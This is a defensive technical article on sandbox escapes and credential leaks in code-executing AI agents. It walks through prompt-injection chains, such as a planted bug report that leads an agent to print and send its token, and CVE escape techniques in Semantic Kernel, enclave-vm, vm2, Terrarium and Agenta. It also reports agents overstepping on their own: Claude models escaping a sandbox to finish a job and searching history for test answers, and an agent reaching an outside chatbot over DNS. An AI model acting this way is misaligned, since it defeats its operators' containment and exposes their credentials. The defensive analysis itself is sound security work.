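# Sandbox escape and credential leaks through tool responses in code-executing AI agents

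## Code-executing agents, their sandboxes and their secrets

A code-executing agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, at least one of which runs code or shell commands. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are the best-known examples. They edit files, install packages, run tests and push changes to repositories, so they need a computer, a network connection and usually passwords or keys. Because much of the code runs before anyone reviews it, developers often confine the agent to a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to limit which files, processes and networks the code can reach.

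This arrangement fails in two main ways. In a sandbox escape, code inside the sandbox, or its output, causes a read, write or execution that the sandbox should have prevented. In a credential leak, one tool reads a secret, such as an API key, during ordinary work, the secret enters the model's context, and another tool sends it out. A leak can expose the key to an outsider without a sandbox escape, even when every component works as designed.

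Academic researchers have paid little attention to either failure. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About two thirds dealt with what goes into the model. Four papers (4.7%) dealt with flaws in what agents do with their tools, a group that includes sandbox escape, and three (3.5%) dealt with code-execution security. So most of the evidence comes from vulnerability reports, companies' engineering posts and preprints by people who build sandboxes, some of whom have a product to promote.

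### The agent loop

A language model produces text and nothing else. In the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers, "The model never runs anything on its own." An ordinary program, which engineers call the harness, does the running. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, and other agents follow much the same steps:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools, with the arguments that each tool takes.
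2. The model produces either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. For a shell tool, the main argument is the command.
3. The harness runs the command, inside a sandbox or outside one.
4. The harness adds whatever came back to the conversation. This is the tool response.
5. The harness sends the longer conversation to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model stops asking for tools.

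A tool response includes everything the command printed, whether or not the task needed it. It also includes failures. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* tells developers to return a tool's error message to the model, flagged as an error, so that the model can correct itself. This is sensible advice, but a program that fails to reach a database may well print the full connection string in its error message, including the password.

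Codex resends the whole conversation history with every request, and Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. If a command prints a key early on, the key therefore stays in the model's context (all the text the model can read when it chooses its next step) for every later decision, until the harness shortens the conversation. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?* points out that the model processes system instructions, user messages and retrieved documents all as tokens and cannot tag any of them as secret. Auth0 sells identity software, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its description of the mechanism is accurate.

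### What a sandbox separates

Developers use four main kinds of sandbox, which differ in how much access the code still has to the host, the machine or process that runs or manages the agent.

| Kind | What it isolates | What it shares with the host | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted language runtime | The program gets only the functions and objects that the runtime supplies | Usually the host process itself, with its memory and permissions | WebAssembly, JavaScript isolates |
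| Operating-system process policy | The kernel refuses an ordinary process certain files, connections or system calls | The kernel, and every file the policy leaves readable | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap and Landlock on Linux |
| Container | The code has its own view of files, processes and network | The kernel, and any folder the operator mounts | Docker |
| MicroVM (small virtual machine) | The code has its own kernel and virtual hardware | The physical machine, the software that manages the virtual machine, and any mounted folder | Firecracker |

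Every program calls on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a connection, so the kernel is the obvious place to attack from inside a container. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on server clusters, warns that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. gVisor, a middle option between a container and a microVM, handles most of the container's system calls in its own substitute kernel, which an attacker has to break first. A microVM goes further and gives the code a separate kernel, but Anthropic's deployment guide for Claude Code cautions that virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor, because much depends on the software that emulates the hardware.

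Restrictions inside a programming language have a poor record. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the company's red team attacked PandasAI, a library that turns questions about data into Python code and runs it. PandasAI filtered the code before running it, but the team bypassed the filter by reaching dangerous functions through other libraries that the permitted libraries had imported. On 20 November 2024 the maintainers confirmed fixes for the original attack, and five days later NVIDIA sent them an updated attack that still worked. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2024-12366. NVIDIA concluded that filtering is worth doing as an extra layer, but that the code still needs a sandbox.

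Stronger isolation also takes longer to start. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) report startup times of roughly 300 milliseconds for a Docker container without administrator rights, 100 for Firecracker and 30 for tools like bubblewrap, compared with 6 for Sandlock, the process sandbox they built. Agents run dozens of short commands a minute, so people notice the difference.

A sandbox can also work correctly but cover too little of what the agent runs. As of October 2026, the command sandbox built into Claude Code is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. When a user turns it on, it covers shell commands and the processes they start. It does not cover the agent's file-editing tools, hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments) or local MCP servers (add-on programs that supply tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol). Codex is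 similar. Bolin writes that its sandbox applies to its own shell tool and that tools from MCP servers must provide their own safeguards. To put everything behind one boundary, users have to run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine.

Many people run coding agents without a sandbox. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed 68 users and found that 38.2% currently used a sandbox and 51.5% never had. He recruited them through his professional network, a startup community and a university course, and presents the result as an informal signal. A third of the respondents worked in security, so sandbox use could easily be lower in the wider population.

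### Where the credentials sit

An agent that deploys software or queries a database needs credentials, and the machine it runs on generally has them lying around already. The usual places are:

- Environment variables, which are named values that a process holds and passes on to the processes it starts. A GitHub token often sits in one called GITHUB_TOKEN.
- Files named .env in the project folder, where developers keep the same sort of values for local work.
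- Files in the user's home directory, such as SSH private keys, the AWS credentials file, and the login files of package managers.
- The metadata service of a cloud machine. This is a fixed network address, commonly 169.254.169.254, that answers programs running on that machine and can give them temporary keys to the owner's cloud account.

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) treats all of these as hazards. The system it describes runs each agent job in its own microVM, never copies credential files into the workspace, and refuses connections to metadata addresses whatever the user's settings allow. Some developers take the shortcut of writing the key into the model's instructions, which is worse than leaving it in any of the places listed above. Auth0 gives the example of a notification tool that takes the server key as an argument, so the developer has to give the model the key to fill in.

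These places matter because of ambient authority. A program with ambient authority can use every permission of the process or account it runs under, without anyone granting those permissions for the task at hand. If a developer can read an SSH key, so can a test script that the developer's agent starts, and so can the installation script of a package that the test script depends on. *Secure agent setup*, part of the documentation of the open-source project Apache Magpie, describes credentials that the agent never reads directly but that a shell subprocess does. Its first layer of defence is therefore a wrapper that removes the AWS, GitHub and Anthropic keys from the environment.

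Sandboxes often remove only part of this authority, because their designers worried more about writing than about reading. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can write only to the working folder and a few others, but they can read nearly the whole computer, including credential files. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that there is no built-in list of credentials to block, so the user has to name each file and variable. Several coding tools have "ignore files" that stop the agent from opening listed files on its own initiative, but these have no effect on a secret that the developer's code has already put into the prompt.

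### Confinement and the confused deputy

Two old papers describe most of the difficulty here. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives data to a service written by someone else. Ordinary access controls can keep the service away from the customer's other files, but they can't stop it from passing the data the customer has to hand over to the service's owner. If the service does its job badly, the customer at least has the bad output as evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

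He sorted the ways a service can leak its customer's data into three groups. Storage channels include files that the service writes and its owner later reads. Legitimate channels are outputs that belong to the job, such as the bill for the service, in which a malicious program can encode a few bits of the customer's data. Covert channels exist for some other purpose. For example, a service can vary how heavily it loads the machine while another program measures the changes in the machine's speed.

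Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program. He thought this impractical, and it mostly is for agents, since they have to fetch packages and call outside services. His next rule, transitivity, permits calls if the customer either trusts the called program or confines it too. A sandbox around shell commands is incomplete by that standard whenever an untrusted tool server runs beside it with the user's full access. He proposed masking for legitimate and covert channels, so that the customer, not the service, determines what goes into them. An easier option was to accept some leakage and limit how much the covert channels can carry.

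The usual compromise today is an allowlist, a rule that lets the agent connect only to listed web domains. This still allows the kind of leak Lampson illustrated with the bill, because the agent can write anything to a permitted host. Ghosh concedes this about Tracekit Box, which controls whom the agent may contact but does not check what it sends. Network filters can also miss channels. Ghosh cites OpenAI's report from September 2026 that a research agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates site names into addresses. The network filter did not cover DNS.

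The other paper, Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), is about authority. It tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the output overwrote the billing information.

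Hardy could not find a line of the compiler's code that was at fault. Checking for the billing file by name wouldn't have helped for long, because there were other sensitive files and there would be more. He thought the problem was that the compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, with no way to specify which applied when it opened a file. He favoured capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a customer without one for the billing file could not direct output to it.

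An agent is the same kind of deputy, but in a worse position. It runs with the operator's credentials and takes the operator's requests, but it also reads text written by people with no authority, and the requests and that text arrive in the same context. Hardy's compiler, by contrast, kept its two file names separate. His remedy still partly applies, because a tool that can only post a comment on one project gives an attacker much less access than a token that opens every repository.

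### Three threat models

The most studied threat is prompt injection by an outsider, who hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or a project's README file. The model follows them as though they came from the user. The attacker needs no access to the machine. Training has made these attacks much harder, but repeated attempts raise the chance of success, and anyone who can post to a public bug tracker can make a hundred of them. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported that, on a benchmark of such attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% succeeded on a single attempt and 5–6% succeeded after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

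The instructions can also come through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the AWS credentials file, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the theft 24 times. That result probably differs from the benchmark figures because, as Anthropic points out, its model-level defences check for departures from what the user wants, and here the request came from the user.

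A malicious add-on is a different threat, since the operator installs it deliberately. If it runs outside the sandbox, it does not need to escape. The add-on might be a plugin, an MCP server or a skill, which is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular task. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, distinguishes the scripts from the instructions. Scripts need a sandbox like any other untrusted code. Plain-language instructions take effect inside the model's context, where the only barrier is the model's tendency to follow some instructions over others. Scanning the code for malware will miss harmful instructions. Anthropic notes that when a tool runs on someone else's server, its owner can change its behaviour after the user has approved it.

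The remaining threat is that an agent may overstep while pursuing its user's task, with no attacker involved. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a job, and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Better models don't obviously reduce this risk, because they misread situations less often but are also better at finding workarounds that nobody thought to block.

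Prasakis argues that the cause of an agent's misbehavior doesn't matter when designing a sandbox, because the designer should assume that the agent is hostile and controls everything inside. That seems right for the sandbox boundary, which should hold against any code, but less so for the measures around it. A filter that searches incoming text for planted instructions won't stop an agent that oversteps unprompted, and vetting add-ons won't protect against instructions planted in a stranger's bug report.

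### A deployment agent with a GitHub token

Suppose a company lets an agent deploy its website. The agent runs in a container whose environment variables include a GitHub token, so it can publish releases and open pull requests. When a deployment fails, an engineer asks the agent to find out why and to check the project's issue tracker for similar reports. The project is public, so anyone can file an issue, and one issue looks like a careful bug report. The person who filed it blames a misconfigured variable, recommends printing the environment to check, and asks affected users to submit the output to a diagnostics page.

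The agent reads the issue and prints its environment variables, as many human engineers would. The tool response lists them, including the token. The agent then sends the listing in a web request to the diagnostics page. The attacker controls that page and so obtains the token without any escape from the container.

This leak involves a combination that Wang and Zheng discuss as the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside, all in one context. They add that a legitimate step often needs all three, so sandboxing a single process cannot remove the danger. A design could still stop this particular leak at several points.

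1. Before the agent starts, the operator can keep the token out of its environment. A credential proxy, a program outside the sandbox that adds the real token to approved requests, lets the agent use GitHub while it holds only a dummy value. A token that works for one repository and expires within the hour can still leak, but it is worth much less to a thief.

2. When the agent fetches the issue, a filter can look for planted instructions. Alternatively, a second model with no token and no network access can read the issue and pass on the facts. Anthropic warns that this can backfire if the main agent gives the summary more trust than it would give the original text.

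3. When the model proposes to print the environment, a person can refuse. This is a weak point to rely on. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission prompts, and this command looks harmless anyway.

4. When the harness starts the command, it can remove the token from the new process's environment. Claude Code's sandbox does this for any variable that the user lists. The printout then contains nothing worth stealing, but a command that needs the token to publish a release loses it too, unless a proxy supplies it by another route.

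5. Before the output enters the context, the harness can search it for the token and blank it out. A search for the exact value misses a token that a command has printed in encoded form. Without a successful search, the token leaves the machine at this stage even if no attacker ever receives it, because the harness sends the context to the model's provider. As Anthropic notes in its comparison of sandboxes, isolation doesn't change what goes to the model.

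6. When the agent makes the web request, egress control, meaning limits on where the agent's code can send traffic, can refuse the unfamiliar address. A more careful attacker would have asked for the listing as a comment on the issue, on a site that the agent must be able to reach. The control also has to cover the tool that makes the request: in Claude Code, the sandbox's list of allowed domains governs shell commands and doesn't limit the built-in tool for fetching web pages.

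After the request has gone out, the company can only revoke the token, and someone has to notice the theft first. Anthropic's engineers warn that people are unlikely to spot it in the logs, which will contain a successful, properly authorised call.

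## Semantic Kernel: a file-transfer tool that wrote to the host

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for building AI agents. It supplies the harness, the program that runs the model's tool calls. In February 2026, Microsoft disclosed a vulnerability in one of the framework's plugins (CVE-2026-25592). The plugin was meant to keep the model's code off the machine that runs the agent, but the flaw let the model write files to that machine. A related flaw in the same plugin could allow the machine's own files, including private keys, to be copied into the sandbox. An attacker could use either flaw without breaking the sandbox itself.

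### The intended design

The plugin, SessionsPythonPlugin, lets an agent run Python in a temporary session in Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps*, Hyper-V, the company's virtual-machine software, fully isolates each session. Microsoft recommends these sessions for potentially malicious code, including code written by a language model.

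Most useful work requires moving files across that boundary. For example, a user might supply a spreadsheet and want back a chart that the code makes from it. The plugin therefore has one helper function for uploads and another for downloads. Both run on the host because they have to read and write its disk. In the session, uploads and downloads use the same folder.

A migration guide from Microsoft (2025) shows how developers would use the helpers. To upload a file, the developer's program gives the file's path on the host and a name for the copy in the session. To download one, the program in the guide's example gives only the file's name in the session. The developer, not the model, decides which host files the helpers access.

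### How the model came to choose the path

In the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, developers make a function available to the model by labeling it KernelFunction. The framework then sends the model the function's name and parameters in a list of tools. In a research post of 7 May 2026, Microsoft explained that the download helper, DownloadFileAsync, had "accidentally" carried this label. The model could therefore set the helper's localFilePath parameter, which determines where the host saves the file, and the helper wrote to that path without checking it.

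The project's public history suggests that "accidentally" is not quite accurate. In June 2024 a user complained on GitHub that the plugin didn't expose the download helper to the model. The change list for version 1.45.0, from early April 2025, reproduced in NewReleases' *github microsoft/semantic-kernel dotnet-1.45.0*, includes the entry "Added missing KernelFunction attribute to DownloadFileAsync". So a developer added the attribute on purpose, perhaps in response to that complaint, and thought its absence was the bug. The change is understandable, since an agent that can draw a chart but can't deliver it is not much use, but presumably nobody considered what else the model could do with the path.

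The session end of the transfer had more protection. Within the session, Azure rejects file paths containing "..", which refers to the parent folder. In May 2025, a month after the label appeared, Microsoft (2025) announced that developers could restrict which web domains the plugin sent requests to. Neither measure affects where the host saves a file.

### From the sandbox to the startup folder

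The attack that Microsoft describes starts with a prompt injection, for example in a document that the agent reads. It then takes three steps:

1. The planted instructions tell the agent to run code that creates a malicious script inside the session. The sandbox is still doing its job at this point, and the script cannot touch the host.
2. The instructions tell the agent to download the script and save it in the host's Windows Startup folder. The helper fetches the file through the session's normal interface and writes it there.
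3. Windows runs the contents of that folder when the user next signs in. The script now runs outside the sandbox.

Hyper-V's isolation stays intact throughout. The agent makes two tool calls of a kind the framework permits, and the host itself writes the file.

This version of the attack works only if the host runs Windows, the agent's process has permission to write to the folder, and somebody signs in. On a server that nobody signs in to, the attacker would need a different target. Miggo, a security company, points out that overwriting system or application files could also lead to code execution. Running the agent under an account with few permissions would leave the attacker fewer targets, because the helper can write only where the agent's process can.

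The case closely resembles Hardy's story of the compiler that overwrote the billing file, except that Hardy's customer typed the file name directly, while here an outsider has to get the model to supply it.

### The upload helper and the host's keys

The upload helper had a similar flaw in the opposite direction, in both the .NET and Python versions. It accepted any path on the host, so planted instructions could make the agent copy an SSH key or another credential into the session. Microsoft mentions this only briefly, but I suspect many attackers would find it more convenient, because it requires no Startup folder or sign-in, only a file that the agent's process can read.

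A key in the session is now in an environment built for untrusted code, though it has not yet reached the attacker. If the session has internet access, code can send the key out directly. Otherwise, the code can print the key, which puts it in the model's context, and another tool can then send it out.

With the direct route, the key never enters the context. Microsoft's migration guide shows that the .NET upload helper returns only the copy's details, such as its name, size and modification time, so a filter that searches tool responses for secrets, like the one in the deployment example above, would find nothing to blank out.

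### Versions, severity and dates

Microsoft published its advisory on 6 February 2026, three months before the research post. The package data in GCVE's *GHSA-2WW3-72RP-WPP4* (2026), a copy of the advisory, lists .NET versions below 1.71.0 and Python versions below 1.39.3 as affected. Python users could easily miss that they are affected, because the advisory's title mentions only .NET and the May post gives only the .NET version number for this vulnerability. Version 1.39.4 is the better upgrade for them because it also fixes CVE-2026-26030, a code-execution flaw in the same framework that the next section covers.

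The CVE record initially listed the wrong fixed version for .NET. The original record, preserved in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), listed 1.70.0, while the current record, MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026), lists 1.71.0. A team that updated before the correction could have installed 1.70.0 and wrongly believed it was safe.

Sources also disagree slightly about severity. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-25592* lists two scores on CVSS, a severity scale from 0 to 10: 10 from GitHub and 9.9 from NIST, the US standards agency. Both scores use the same ratings, including "low" for the privileges an attacker needs. The CVSS formula adds about 6.05 for impact to about 3.11 for ease of exploitation, multiplies the sum by 1.08 because the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, and rounds up to 9.9. A score of 10 would require a rating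 of "none" for privileges. That rating could be justified, since someone who plants instructions on a public web page needs no account, but GitHub entered "low".

Neither score describes the risk to a particular application. Kentico, which makes website software, shipped a product containing the vulnerable package. In *Security advisory 2026-02-23* (2026), Kentico reported that its product never used the plugin, so an attacker could not reach the flaw, and scored its own exposure at 0. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, knew of no exploitation as of 9 February, according to its assessment in the MITRE record, but that was before Microsoft published the attack chain.

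### The fix

Microsoft removed the KernelFunction label from the download helper, so the framework no longer offers it to the model. The company says this change alone breaks the attack chain, which is correct for the chain described above. It would not protect a developer who writes a new tool that passes a path from the model to the helper, so Microsoft also added a check on the path itself.

The check first converts the path to canonical form, the single full path that remains after the program has worked out every shortcut. Suppose a developer allows downloads only into /agent/files, and the model supplies this path:

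/agent/files/../settings.json

The path begins with /agent/files, so a simple text comparison would accept it. But ".." means the parent folder, so the operating system would write to /agent/settings.json, outside the permitted folder. If the program converts the path to its canonical form first, it compares /agent/settings.json with the permitted folder and refuses the write. The comparison must also match whole folder names, because /agent/files-old begins with the same characters as /agent/files.

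Security engineers call this trick path traversal, and it is much older than AI agents. OpenStack's *Restrict path access to prevent path traversal* cites a 2011 flaw in which unpacking an untrusted archive could overwrite files on the host. The CVE record puts the Semantic Kernel flaw in the same class, although the attacker didn't need "..". The original helper didn't restrict writes to particular folders, so the full path of the Startup folder was enough. Converting paths to canonical form became important once the fix added a list of permitted folders.

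According to Miggo, the .NET version uses GetFullPath for the conversion and the Python version uses realpath. Unlike GetFullPath, realpath also follows symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to a file or folder elsewhere. A check that relies on GetFullPath alone would therefore accept a path through a link that leads out of the permitted folder. This gap is much smaller than the original one, because someone would first have to place such a link there, and the download helper writes only ordinary files.

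The last part of the fix is the allowlist of folders. A denylist that blocked the Startup folder by name would have been easier to add but, as with Hardy's billing file, would have left other sensitive locations open. Miggo adds that uploads now stay off until the developer turns on a setting called EnableDangerousFileUploads and lists the folders the agent may upload from.

For anyone who couldn't upgrade, the advisory recommended a function invocation filter, which is code the developer writes to inspect a tool call's arguments before the tool runs. Semantic Kernel has had these filters in general release since November 2024 (Microsoft, *Announcing the GA Release of Filters for .NET and Python*, 2024). Developers could have blocked the attack from the day the label appeared, but only if they had noticed the danger. A later change to another part of Semantic Kernel, in a copy hosted by Morph,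 addressed this problem by turning a restriction on by default, because the earlier version protected only developers who had discovered the setting.

### How far to distrust the model's arguments

Microsoft concludes from the case that "your LLM is not a security boundary" and that developers must treat any tool parameter the model can influence as attacker-controlled.

The Anthropic benchmark described earlier supports the first claim, because attackers who could adapt and keep trying succeeded too often for the model to be the only barrier between a stranger's web page and a Startup folder. But Microsoft goes too far when it says that the model "isn't the issue" because it behaves as designed. A model that ignored the planted instructions would have stopped this attack. Microsoft itself advises checking the model's input for malicious intent, as well as watching the host for signs such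 as an agent process that writes scripts to startup folders.

The rule about parameters is a sound default, but how a developer should handle a hostile parameter depends on the parameter's purpose. A program can check a file path against a list, but it can't reliably check arbitrary Python code, as NVIDIA showed by repeatedly bypassing the PandasAI filter. Such code has to run in a sandbox. An email body is even harder to secure, because checking it for every possible encoding of a secret is impractical and a sandbox doesn't help when the tool's purpose is to send the message out.

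It is often better to give the model fewer parameters. A download tool could accept only a file name, while the host sets the folder. The tool would still need to reject names containing path separators or "..", but the agent could deliver its chart. Other sandboxes face the same problem wherever they move files across the boundary. Docker has had its own file-copy flaw, which a later section covers.

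A correct path check still doesn't examine a file's contents. If a program on the host automatically runs scripts from a permitted download folder, the attacker can save one there. If a developer allows uploads from a project folder that contains a .env file, the agent can still copy that file's keys into the sandbox.

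## Sandboxes inside a language runtime: enclave-vm, vm2, Terrarium and Agenta

Semantic Kernel's plugin ran the model's Python in a separate virtual machine. Many developers choose a lighter design that runs the model's code in the same process as the application and relies on the programming language to restrict it. In 2026, researchers found ways to escape several such sandboxes, including two built for code that language models write.

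These sandboxes are attractive because code starts almost at once and can call the application's functions directly. CodeCall, a plugin for the MCP server framework FrontMCP, depends on this. It lets the model write a short JavaScript program that calls many tools instead of requesting them one at a time. Platforms for testing AI applications have a similar need because their users write small programs, called evaluators, to score a model's answers. Langfuse (2026), which runs such a platform, notes that evaluators typically finish in hundreds of milliseconds and keep nothing between runs, so many of them don't need the files and package installation that agent sandboxes provide.

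Trusted and untrusted code share one process, so the sandbox protects the host only by keeping certain objects out of the untrusted code's reach. A single mistake can break that protection.

### A failed tool call in enclave-vm

Enclave-vm is the sandbox behind CodeCall. Its worst-known flaw, CVE-2026-22686, depends on how JavaScript links objects together.

When an object lacks a property that a program tries to read, JavaScript looks in a second object, called its prototype, then in the prototype's own prototype, and so on along a chain. A prototype usually also links to a constructor, the function that makes objects of that kind. Like other functions, a constructor links to a constructor named Function, which can turn text into working code. A program can therefore start from almost any object and, in a few steps, reach the means to create new code.

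This is harmless if every object comes from inside the sandbox. The sandbox has its own copies of JavaScript's built-in objects, and code made with its copy of Function sees only what the sandbox contains. But the host has its own copies too, and code made with the host's Function runs with the host's powers. GCVE's *GHSA-7QM7-455J-5P63* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' advisory, explains how sandboxed code could get there:

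1. The program calls a tool in a way that fails. Asking for a tool that doesn't exist is enough.
2. The host creates an error object, and enclave-vm passes that object to the program as the tool response.
3. The program follows the links from the error to its prototype, to the error constructor and finally to the host's Function.
4. The program uses Function to create and run code on the host, where it can read environment variables and files and use the network.

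An error message can leak a password in its text, as with the failed database connection described earlier. Here, code could escape the sandbox through the error object itself, regardless of the text.

The maintainers fixed the flaw, which scored 10 out of 10 for severity, in version 2.7.0, released on 9 January 2026. They advise rebuilding every error inside the sandbox before the program receives it, so that it links only to the sandbox's own objects. The text of their advisory lists versions below 2.6.0 as affected, but OSV's *CVE-2026-22686* (2026) also includes 2.6.0.

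Less than a month after the fix, on 5 February, a second advisory, OSV's *GHSA-x39w-8vm5-5m3p* (2026), described another escape, this time from version 2.7.0 and again through error objects. A program that calls itself endlessly makes Node.js, the system that runs JavaScript outside browsers, raise an error of its own, and a bug in Node's vm module lets host objects leak out with that error. Researchers had described the bug in 2023. This escape scored only 6.4, on a newer version of the CVSS scale, although it also allowed commands to run on the host.

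By then the package had a new name, @enclave-vm/core, and the fix came out only under that name, in version 2.10.1. The advisory lists no fixed version of the original package, so anyone who still installs enclave-vm is exposed. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-27597*, version 2.11.1 of the new package closed another escape, which also scored 10. It is unclear whether the maintainers have kept up the project since.

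### vm2 and its repeated fixes

The older library vm2 is far more widely used, with about 1.1 million downloads a week according to Snyk. It places proxies, stand-in objects that inspect each interaction, between the sandbox and the host. This can prevent leaks like enclave-vm's, but only if the proxies handle every feature of JavaScript and Node correctly, and new versions of Node keep adding features.

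vm2's creator, Patrik Simek, discontinued it in 2023 because of "an escape so complicated that fixing it seems impossible", but later revived it. Versio.io's *vm2 releases, versions & end-of-life (EOL) dates* shows a new release line from October 2025. As of mid-November 2026, it lists 3.12.2, released on 8 September, as the latest version. So vm2 is actively maintained, but Versio.io also counts known vulnerabilities in 37 of its 38 versions.

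GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* lists 45 advisories for 2026, compared with four for 2023. Some describe crashes or leaked data, but many describe full control of the host. Several of the new flaws bypass earlier fixes. One series involves an option that lets sandboxed code create further sandboxes and set their rules. After a 2023 escape, vm2 blocked the use of this option with a module setting of "false". If developers left the setting out, however, their code passed the check and the sandbox stayed open. A later check required a real configuration but accepted an empty list.

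Another vm2 fix was meant to stop sandboxed code from calling dangerous functions indirectly. OSV's *GHSA-cfcw-xp6x-25gj* (August 2026) reports that an indirect call to an indirect call still got through. Version 3.11.6 fixed that, but researchers escaped from that version using an error object that vm2 had not fully cleaned.

Developers can also allow sandboxed code to load some of Node's built-in modules, and vm2 has a denylist meant to block dangerous modules even if the developer allows them. Until version 3.12.1 the list omitted child_process, which starts other programs. Sandboxed code could therefore load it, but only if the developer had allowed that module or all modules.

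Code in vm2 could sometimes steal credentials without running anything on the host. A GitHub advisory from May 2026 described three diagnostic modules that exposed data from the whole process if the developer had allowed them. Sandboxed code could use one of them to read authorization headers and session tokens from the host's web requests. Version 3.11.4 fixed this.

The number of advisories partly reflects how many people are looking for flaws, so a sandbox with none may just be one that no one has tried to break. Kodem's *vm2 Sandbox Escape Vulnerabilities* (2026) described the disclosures up to mid-May as research, with no reports of real attacks, but vm2's maintainers expect more escapes. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-47208* notes that supplying malicious code to vm2 is easy because running untrusted code is its main purpose. If an agent writes the code, a successful prompt injection could be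 enough to exploit an escape.

### Objects and libraries that the sandbox supplied

Terrarium, from the AI company Cohere, ran Python through Pyodide, a version of Python for WebAssembly, a format that confines a program to its own block of memory. Pyodide ran in a Node.js process inside a Docker container. But Terrarium also gave the Python code a few JavaScript objects, including an imitation of the "document" object that web pages use. *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026), from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, traces CVE-2026-5752 to that object. Cohere's developers had created it as an ordinary JavaScript object, so Python code could follow its prototype chain to the host's Function constructor.

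An attacker could then run commands inside the container as root, the most powerful account. The container still separated the attacker from the rest of the machine, but it didn't protect its own environment variables or the databases on its network.

CERT/CC notified Cohere in February 2026 and published its note on 21 April. Early reports, such as Claw Times' *Cohere Terrarium Sandbox Escape (CVE-2026-5752, CVSS 9.3) Enables Root Code Execution*, therefore described the flaw as unpatched. Three days after publication, CERT/CC revised the note to say that Cohere had released a patched version, 1.0.1, and archived the project. The CVE record, as reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-5752 (GCVE-0-2026-5752)*, still lists 1.0.1 as affected, so a vulnerability scanner may flag the only patched version. Moving off Terrarium is the better course anyway, because it will receive no more patches.

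Terrarium's escape bypassed WebAssembly, but WebAssembly runtimes also have flaws. *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reported fixes for two flaws in Cranelift, the compiler inside the widely used runtime Wasmtime.

Agenta, an open-source platform for building and testing AI applications, made a different mistake by permitting an unsafe library. Its server ran users' evaluators under RestrictedPython, which limits what Python code can do, but its short list of permitted libraries included numpy, the standard library for numerical work. NVD's *CVE-2026-27952 Detail* explains that numpy exposes one of Python's inspection modules. Through that module, an evaluator could reach every other module the process had loaded, including the one that runs system commands. Any logged-in user of a self-hosted server could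 therefore take over its API process. NVIDIA had bypassed PandasAI's filter in much the same way.

Version 0.48.1 removed numpy from the list, which closed the hole but took away a library that many evaluators would want. Agenta dropped RestrictedPython from version 0.60 onward. Agenta's *Custom Code Evaluator* describes the replacement for self-hosted servers, where evaluators run by default in a restricted Python sandbox without access to files, the network or the host. Operators can instead run evaluators in Daytona, a remote sandbox service, or without a sandbox if they trust the people who write the code. Agenta now also runs whole agents, and its *Sandbox isolation and security* warns that local runs do not isolate agents from each other.

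### Semantic Kernel's denylist and its replacement

CVE-2026-26030, the second Semantic Kernel flaw, shows more directly why lists of forbidden code fail. It affected Python agents that used the default configuration of a search tool for records held in memory. Microsoft demonstrated it with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called the tool with "Paris" as the city. The framework inserted that value into a line of Python that selected matching records, then ran the line. A value with a quotation mark in the right place could end the city name early, and Python would treat the rest as code. An attacker could therefore inject code by getting the model to search for such a value.

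The framework's developers had foreseen this and added three protections. The framework accepted only a lambda, which is a one-line function. It rejected any line containing a name on a denylist, such as "eval" or "open", and it ran the line without Python's usual built-in functions.

Microsoft's researchers got past all three. They put the attack inside a lambda and used names missing from the list, including those for loading a module and running a system command. They didn't need the built-in functions, because a program can go from a Python value to its class, then search the other classes in memory for one that loads modules. This route through classes is Python's counterpart to the prototype chain.

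Version 1.39.4 replaced most of this with allowlists. A filter may now contain only certain kinds of syntax, such as comparisons, arithmetic and fixed values, and may call only approved functions. The only name it can use on its own is the lambda's parameter, which stands for the record being checked. The fourth layer is still a denylist, which blocks the attributes that lead from a value to its class.

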